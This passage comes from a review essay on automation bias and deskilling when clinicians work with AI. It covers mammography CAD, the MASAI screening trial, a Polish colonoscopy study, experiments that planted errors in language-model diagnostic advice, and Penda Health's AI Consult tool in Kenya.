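Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of such errors in 2004. Twenty readers judged 60 sets of mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with the CAD output available. The researchers chose cases so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers, an unusually high proportion. The results surprised them, so they had 19 other readers judge the same images without CAD. The readers with CAD found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Part of the gap may reflect differences in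 skill between the two groups.

CAD also disappointed in routine use. Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported in 2007 that radiologists at US centers became less accurate after the centers adopted it, and Constance Lehman and colleagues found in 2015 that it did not improve accuracy. According to Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists mostly rejected one study suggesting that CAD might do more harm than good. They criticized the study's design but agreed that some colleagues were misusing the software.

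Today's systems learn from large collections of images and are much better at finding cancer, but readers can still be misled when the AI fails to mark one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians who work with AI, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast screening program read 60 examinations without AI and again with it. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. False marks did less harm. Readers correctly cleared a median of 39% of the cancer-free images that the AI had wrongly marked when they used it, and 21% when they did not (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The readers therefore relied too much on the AI mainly when it failed to mark a cancer, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

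The timing of the software's marks can affect how many cancers people miss. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* compared participants who saw the marks immediately with others who first searched the image without them. Those who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. But when the marks were correct, they missed 11% of cancers, compared with 6% for participants who saw the marks immediately, apparently because some of them stuck to their first impression.

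The software's assessment of a whole image can have the same effect as a mark on part of it. In the experiments reported in *The message matters*, participants missed more cancers when the software gave no warning or recommended against calling the woman back. The effect was stronger when a message accompanied every image.

### Planted errors and experience

In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the software's suggestion is wrong. According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. They were shown suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

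| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right. The last column matters more for review, because the reviewer is there to catch the software's errors. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in fewer than half of cases.

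This weakness would barely show in average accuracy if the software seldom erred. For example, if the software were wrong for 1 image in 50 and inexperienced readers responded as they did in the experiment, they would still rate 78.5% of images correctly while correcting only one software error in five.

Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how accurate the radiologists would have been alone. If the correct suggestions helped them, the drop from the first column to the second overstates the harm from the wrong ones. No patient's care depended on the ratings, and Sánchez notes that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, but they would also have less reason to doubt a system that is nearly always right.

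*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test of nine readers looking for bulges in brain arteries. Experience protected them from AI errors better than it did in Dratsch's study. When the AI marked a harmless feature, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, but for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. The test had only three readers at each experience level, so the difference from Dratsch's result may come from the people or the task.

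### How the MASAI trial assigns readers

European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether software could choose the images that need a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and its early results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

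Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10.

| Risk score | Radiologists | What the software adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score and marks on suspicious areas |
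| 10 | Two | The score and marks |
| Top 1% of scores | Two | The score, marks and a special flag |

The radiologist could see the score from the start, but the marks were hidden, and she was instructed to read the image before turning them on. She then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests, and could take a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. If an examination was specially flagged, she was instructed to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

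Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the score first to create a "beneficial bias," so that readers would be more willing to clear low-risk images and more alert with high-risk ones. This relies on the same tendency that misled the radiologists in Dratsch's study. It helps if the scores are good, but a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who has just seen that score.

The workload depends almost entirely on the share of examinations that go to two radiologists. Call this share *h*. Then

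share of readings saved = (1 − *h*)/2.

In the trial, 7.2% of examinations scored 10, which implies 46% fewer readings. The actual reduction was 44.2%, with 61,248 readings compared with 109,692 in the control group. The difference between the two percentages appears to come mostly from the joint meetings, which both groups needed about equally often.

Radiologists in the AI group also found cancer in more women, 338 compared with 262, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The ratio between these rates was 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The number of false alarms was similar, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the other. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they were confined to where they began. Some in situ cancers never become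 dangerous, so finding more of them can lead to unnecessary treatment. But about half of the additional in situ cancers were of the most aggressive grade, and none were of the lowest.

The radiologists often disagreed with the software, recalling only 38.9% of the women with specially flagged examinations despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. Hernström and colleagues take this as a reason to leave the final decision to radiologists. Recalling all 3,800 women with a score of 10 would have more than tripled the number of recalls.

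### Cancers between screenings

The trial's main outcome was interval cancer, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. This outcome was chosen because screening with the software could find more cancers and still miss important ones. An increase in interval cancers would have suggested that removing the second reader was unsafe.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found no sign that AI increased interval cancers. They reported 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if its interval cancer rate could be no more than 20% higher, and the upper confidence limit of 18%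 met that test. But the data do not establish a reduction, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, also points out that the 12% difference was not statistically significant.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The sensitivity figures can be reconstructed from the counts. The interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group, so

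sensitivity with AI = 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%, and without AI = 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%.

Most of the improvement comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, since there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the most favorable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. Without the software, most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment later, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

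The results also come from one country, one AI system and 16 radiologists, nearly all with more than five years of screening experience. Radiologists in the AI group found fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, than those in the control group (31 compared with 40). Chance could easily explain this difference, but a rise in total detection can hide a fall in the detection of one type of cancer.

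### Dividing cases instead of checking every output

MASAI kept a radiologist on every examination. In a *Radiology* editorial, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol go further and argue for role separation, in which software and radiologists do different parts of the work. *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI, radiologists*, in Radiology Business, describes one version in which software handles some images, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

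Rajpurkar bases his argument on the poor results of shared reading. He told Radiology Today that radiologists with AI assistance sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its correct findings, which he calls automation neglect. Radiologists can't make either mistake if they never see the software's findings.

The benefit of a human check depends on how many of the software's misses it catches. Write *s* for the software's sensitivity and *c* for the share of its missed cancers that the radiologist finds. If she accepts all of its correct findings, then

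share of cancers that both miss = (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*).

Suppose the software finds 80 of 100 cancers. At the rates in the eye-tracking study, a radiologist who sees its output would find about 8 of the other 20, and one who reads alone would find about 14. Patients are safer if the software and the radiologist read independently and somebody compares their answers. If the software reads alone, *c* is zero and all 20 cancers go undetected.

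Several studies have tested software as an independent reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. The systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this pairing found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), while AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). ScreenTrustCAD also added AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Examinations with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional double reading.

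When independent readers disagree, a person has to settle the disagreement. Digital Health's *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer* (2026) reports on a British study in which Google's AI found more cancers than human readers did. A third expert had to step in more often when the AI was one of the two readers, which takes up some of the time saved by replacing a radiologist. Results also vary between hospitals and products. AuntMinnieEurope's *Study* describes an earlier evaluation at the University Hospital of Derby and Burton, where AI recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers.

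MASAI only partly separated the roles of software and radiologist, because the software decided which mammograms got a second reading and also helped radiologists read them. The trial cannot show which of these uses increased cancer detection. It also does not show that software could clear low-risk images alone, since a radiologist read every one and could also act on symptoms the woman reported. In the AI group, 169 recalls were for symptoms rather than for anything on the image. A screening program that let software clear images alone would need another way to identify these women.

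Software that reads cases alone could also have a silent fault like the one that affected QRISK2, and no radiologist would be there to notice an odd result. In *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, Rajpurkar told the Radiological Society of North America that independent certification bodies may be needed. He also hopes for general systems that can do most of a senior trainee's work, but says "we're not there yet."

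### Colonoscopy after the software is switched off

All of these arrangements except AI alone depend on radiologists who can find cancer by themselves. A Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, raised the possibility that regularly working with AI weakens this ability.

During a colonoscopy, the software marks possible polyps on the video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 patients in which AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8%.

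Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centers introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others. The researchers looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, excluding the first 100 examinations at each center after the change. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

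The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the study's leaders, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI, according to Rogelberg (2025).

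The study did not randomize doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so other changes could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the centers introduced AI to 1,382 afterward, including those done with AI. The waiting-list patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture, and the records gave no reason for 37% of the colonoscopies done without AI. Busier doctors may also have inspected each bowel more quickly, but the researchers had no data on inspection time.

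The results with AI make it more plausible that the patients differed between the two periods. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also less than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. If AI helps and the patients were similar, the rate should have risen. A loss of skill could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without AI, but so could a group of patients with fewer adenomas.

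Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. At the center with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, the rate fell by 12.1 percentage points. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to the same level. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, was about 6 per 100 colonoscopies in both periods.

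AI could also have changed the doctors' work in ways other than deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. When considering other changes over time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument favors a lapse in attention over a loss of skill, and a lapse might be easier to reverse.

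If using AI makes clinicians worse at working without it, this could distort trials in which the same clinicians do both. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look better in such trials partly for this reason. The MASAI trial could have the same problem because its radiologists read images from both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's to read, but nothing in its results shows that this happened.

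No study has yet confirmed the Polish result. Sánchez searched the literature in July and August 2026 and found no other direct evidence of deskilling from AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls the study a reassuring signal. Budzyń and colleagues want randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor works under both conditions in random order.

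### Deskilling and the clinician as a safeguard

Deskilling would make a clinician a weaker check on software even if she reviewed every image carefully. Suppose software marks the adenomas of 90 out of 100 patients who have them, and a doctor working unaided would find adenomas in 70% of the other 10. Together they miss 3 patients. If her unaided ability falls by about a fifth, as the detection rate did in Poland, she finds adenomas in only 55% of those 10, and together they miss an average of 4.5 patients.

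The number of missed patients has risen by half, but a clinic that tracks total detection might not notice, because that rate has dropped only from 97% to 95.5%. The loss would be much more visible during a software failure, when the doctor would find adenomas in 55 of the 100 patients instead of 70.

A second radiologist can make up for a colleague's declining skill, but a mammography program that uses AI to replace most second readings largely removes this safeguard. In the MASAI trial, about 93% of examinations in the AI group were read by only one radiologist. New radiologists in such a program may never develop the unaided skill that the trial's experienced readers already had.

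Measuring doctors' unaided skill requires them to do some work without the software. The Polish researchers could compare the two periods only because doctors in the trial worked without AI on certain days. A clinic that did the same would learn whether its doctors could still perform well alone, but patients examined on those days would go without software that may help find more adenomas. In mammography, testing readers on old images avoids this problem, although they may behave differently when they know that no patient is waiting for the result.

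## Experiments with wrong advice from AI

A language model can give a physician a diagnosis with reasons in full sentences. This gives her more to check than a mark on a mammogram, but it may also persuade her more easily. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers have instead planted errors in the advice, measured how much worse physicians do, and tried several ways of helping them notice the errors.

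### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Trust or Verify?* by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) sets out the protocol for a trial among physicians in Pakistan. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

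Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. The physicians could use conventional reference sources and could also consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o. Half received six recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six.

Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with correct advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered the average even though some physicians never looked at the advice.

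The averages also understate what happened when the advice was wrong, because they include three vignettes with correct advice. Physicians in the flawed-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If all the vignettes were equally hard and the groups did equally well where both had correct advice, the share *x* for the three flawed vignettes follows from

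(90.5 + *x*)/2 = 76.1, so *x* = 61.7%.

On these assumptions, the errors lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases where they occurred, but physicians still diagnosed three out of five of those cases correctly. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

### Automation bias or just wrong information

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu dispute the interpretation, arguing that the result shows the ordinary effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. Even without a computer involved, a physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter will probably do worse than one who reads the correct diagnosis.

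The term automation bias comes from aviation research, where it had a narrower meaning. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultation, quotes an argument by Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to use all the information they have. In this sense, a physician with automation bias stops looking because a machine has already given an answer. Another physician may look as carefully as ever and still believe a wrong statement. Both lose marks, so their scores don't show which of them had automation bias. The trial's registry entry, also titled *Trust or Verify?*, still treats a larger gap in scores as stronger automation bias.

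Two more groups would help settle the question. One would diagnose the same vignettes without any advice. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, so the 14-point difference they found combines the harm from the errors with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

That help can be large. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes another Pakistani trial, in which 58 physicians reviewed six vignettes. Those with a language model averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. The two trials may have differed in their cases and grading, but physicians whose advice was wrong half the time quite possibly still did better than they would have with no advice.

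The other missing group would receive exactly the same wrong advice, attributed to a human specialist. Then

effect of wrong information = score with no advice − score with wrong advice from a person, and

added effect of automation = score with wrong advice from a person − score with the same advice from AI.

For example, physicians might score 70% alone and 55% with the wrong advice, whether or not they believed it came from AI. Automation would then have no added effect, and Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right. If physicians instead scored 45% when they believed the advice came from AI and 55% otherwise, automation would account for 10 of the 25 points lost.

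Some evidence favors the critics. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an article on the news site Bioengineer.org, reports a randomized study of internal medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as a specialist's and adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, whichever source they believed the advice came from, so the label "AI" does not seem to make physicians more compliant. Automation could still affect them, however, because a model can answer instantly for every patient, while a specialist gives an opinion on a few difficult ones. A physician who always has an answer waiting may get out of the habit of looking for her own.

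Neither comparison would show whether the physicians trusted the advice too much. Trusting a usually reliable adviser is sensible, even though it sometimes leads to a mistake. Take a case with two possible diagnoses, where the physician alone is right with probability *d*, the adviser with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, then

chance that the adviser is right = *a*(1 − *d*) / [*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)].

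With *d* = 70% and *a* = 90%, the adviser is right in 79% of disagreements, so the physician should usually accept its advice. If *a* falls to 50%, the adviser is right in only 30% of disagreements, and she should usually keep her own answer. Participants in the flawed-advice group did not know that half of the recommendations contained errors, so some of their apparent over-reliance may have been a reasonable response to advice they expected to be better.

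The dispute affects how hospitals should guard against wrong advice. If physicians are equally vulnerable to wrong advice from any source, warnings about computers will do little, and hospitals should concentrate on making the advice more accurate and giving physicians something independent to check it against. If physicians stop examining the case themselves because the advice comes from a computer, changing when and how the software presents it is more likely to help.

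### Confidence ratings from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such change in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-5.1. In both groups, three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

One group also saw a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge included ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to anchor physicians' expectations, and an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light color. The researchers calculated each case rating by averaging assessments from three other language models of different families. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

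A general accuracy figure cannot reveal which answers are wrong, so the traffic light presumably did most of the work. The trial tested both parts together, however, and the 7.6 points cover all six vignettes. They combine the effect on wrong advice, which physicians should doubt more, with the effect on right advice, which they should not. Write *W* and *R* for the gain in score on each. Since the vignettes were evenly split,

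(*W* + *R*)/2 = 7.6.

If the nudge did not affect physicians' scores when the advice was right, it raised their scores by 15.2 points when the advice was wrong. If low ratings also made them doubt some right advice and lowered their scores there by 4 points, the gain on wrong advice was 19.2 points. Both possibilities fit the trial's overall result, but they would have opposite effects in a clinic where only 5% of the advice was wrong. The average score would rise by about 0.8 points under the first possibility and fall by 2.8 under the second, in which physicians would doubt right advice far more often than they caught wrong advice.

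The ratings also call for caution because they came from three other AI models. The researchers deliberately inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so models that could assess the case correctly would tend to disagree with them. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one and give it a green light. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that clinicians who use AI to check AI end up "cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them."

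Physicians cannot safely rely on a model's own confidence score. Lange's team observed models giving the same score to a textbook case and to a patient unlike any they had been trained on. The team proposes a framework called BODHI, which pushes a model to express doubt and ask for missing information. BODHI raised the rate of asking an appropriate clarifying question from less than 8% to 97% in one model and from zero to about 74% in another. Unlike a yellow light that signals uncertainty, a question gives the physician something to find out. So far, the team has tested BODHI only on vignettes.

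### Explanations as an aid to review

Physicians could also judge the advice better if they knew what it was based on. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause.

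According to Physician's Weekly, clinicians first saw two vignettes without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one, which makes the same kind of error for a whole type of patient. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. These were image-based explanations, which typically highlight the areas that most influenced the model.

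With the standard model and explanations, accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline. With the biased model it fell by 11.3 points, and explanations did not mitigate the harm. A highlighted patch on an X-ray can show a clinician which area the model relied on, but not how the model interpreted it or whether the same patch would have led to a different answer in a younger patient.

These figures also show how average accuracy can conceal biased advice. If a share *w* of the predictions is biased, clinicians do better on average as long as

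4.4(1 − *w*) > 11.3*w*, or *w* < 28%.

Diagnosis at a hospital could therefore improve overall even if one in five of the model's predictions were biased, and all of the harm would fall on the patients the model misjudges.

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it looks worse when the advice is wrong. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of AI advice on chest X-rays, classifies explanations by their quality and by whether the advice is right. A poor explanation of wrong advice is "revealing" because it exposes the error, and a good explanation of right advice is "convincing." A good explanation can also make wrong advice "misleading," and a poor one can make right advice "confusing." *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports an experiment with 28 clinicians in which increasing levels of explanation did not always improve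 trust or diagnosis of breast cancer.

Written reasoning from a language model might help a physician more than a highlighted image, because she can check each step against what she knows. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and three received GPT-4's advice, each in a different format. The researchers left GPT-4's own errors in the advice and added none.

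| Format of the advice | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Radiologists who gave the model's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

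The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists repeated wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare diagnosis, so the column gives little support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Some of the gain from the reasoning came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong. That restriction also removed cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

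More worryingly, radiologists who received a list of five possible diagnoses from GPT-4 were far more likely to repeat the first one when it was wrong. Medical students learn to write such lists so that they do not settle on a diagnosis too early, but the radiologists may have taken the other four entries as a sign that somebody had already considered the alternatives.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and also found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, including their trust in incorrect recommendations. The reviewers want research to aim for "appropriate trust," in which clinicians rely on AI only when its advice warrants it.

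### Hiding doubtful advice or asking for a judgment first

A system that could detect when it was likely to be wrong might withhold its advice in those cases. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* evaluated this strategy for a severe lung condition. The AI model was more accurate on easy chest X-rays and physicians on difficult ones, and a procedure in which the model read first and deferred to physicians when uncertain did better than either alone. Such evaluations usually combine answers that people and software gave separately, which assumes that a physician who learns that the AI has withheld its advice will decide as if there were no AI.

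Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you." The researchers could hide every wrong prediction because they knew the right diagnoses. They also hid a few correct predictions to make the system less perfect.

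| Where the AI was wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Clinician sees the wrong prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Software withholds the prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The 12-point drop from the first row to the second is better evidence of harm than the Pakistani result, because the comparison is between wrong advice and no advice. It doesn't show whether a colleague's wrong opinion would have had the same effect. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could have contributed to the drop.

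Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the diagnoses still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a treatment may be more dangerous for these patients than giving an unneeded one. Missed treatments increased by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

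Real software would do worse than this, because nobody can give it a list of its mistakes. Confidence ratings have the same weakness, since they depend on the software detecting its own errors. Asking clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the advice avoids this problem.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulation in which physicians examined a mannequin and the records of six patients with sepsis. An experimenter playing the bedside nurse asked them to prescribe fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, before and after seeing an AI's recommendations, which were safe in some cases and unsafe in others. The first answer gives researchers a baseline for the same physician and the same patient. If correct answers fell from 62 to 50 in 100 cases with wrong advice, 12 physicians could have abandoned a correct answer, or 17 could have done so while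 5 others corrected a mistake. Researchers can tell which happened by comparing each physician's two answers, but not from group averages.

In patient care, making a judgment before seeing the advice gives the clinician something to compare it with, as the developers of Quick Medical Reference intended. It can also make her stubborn, as it apparently did with some participants in the mammography experiment on the timing of software marks. The procedure takes time, and a tired doctor can satisfy it by typing the first diagnosis that occurs to her. None of the studies above compared it directly with explanations or confidence ratings, so the main argument for it is that it doesn't depend on the software to detect its own errors.

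### Trials in which advice helped, and the limits of vignettes

Trials with planted errors measure the harm that wrong advice can do, while other trials measure the effect of the model's normal answers. Ethan Goh and colleagues ran the first of two such trials in late 2023, giving physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine an hour for up to six vignettes. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial, on patient care tasks in which information arrived in stages, found a modest improvement.

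Physicians can evidently lose some of the benefit of AI by rejecting good advice. In the Pakistani trial of 58 physicians, the language model alone scored higher than physicians who used it, although the physicians with the model did better in about a third of cases. Jackson and colleagues found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, although the studies disagreed.

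Vignette studies are good for showing that advice changes decisions. The researchers know the right answer, control the advice and assign it at random, so a difference between groups has few other explanations. These studies are much less informative about how often wrong advice would harm patients, partly because the researchers choose how many errors the advice contains, as in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

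Researchers can plant a mistake in a case that most physicians would solve unaided, but a model's own mistakes may occur more often in hard cases, where the physician is also unsure. If so, planted errors could exaggerate both how often wrong advice changes a correct decision and how often a reviewer would catch the error.

The experiments differ from clinical practice in ways that could make wrong advice either harder or easier to catch. A physician with a real patient can repeat an examination, order a test or wait a day to see whether the treatment works. But Qazi's participants had about 12 minutes per vignette and no interruptions. The survey by Jabbour and colleagues took about 20 minutes for nine cases, which is probably closer to the pace of a busy ward.

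Clinicians sometimes act on wrong automated advice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians accepted the software's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

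## A language model that checks clinicians' work at Penda Health

In most of the vignette experiments, physicians saw the model's advice while they were still working out a diagnosis. AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, instead has a language model from OpenAI check clinicians' findings and decisions for errors after they record them. In two studies that randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without the tool, physicians who read the notes judged care to be better with it, but neither study showed that patients recovered better.

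Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who can diagnose and prescribe alone after three years of training and a one-year internship. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes how one clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, examined a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow box on her screen displayed a note about his fast heart rate and advice to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect.

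### The first version

Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024 as a button that clinicians could press for feedback on a visit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by a panel of Kenyan physicians of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had pressed the button. The model's advice was potentially harmful in 115 of them (7.8%), most often because it recommended an unsuitable drug. It also misread local abbreviations, taking "FGC" (fair general condition) to mean female genital circumcision. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had been harmed by the advice.

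Clinicians acted at least partly on 58% of the harmful advice but on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The two figures measure different things, so the gap may not show serious over-reliance. The researchers re-examined the most serious cases and found that in many, the model had failed to object to a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "follow" that advice by changing nothing, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant revising the plan.

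Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, a sample of that size would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing none. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, so either the two groups of reviewers applied different standards or the quality of the answers changed between the reviews.

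### Green, yellow and red

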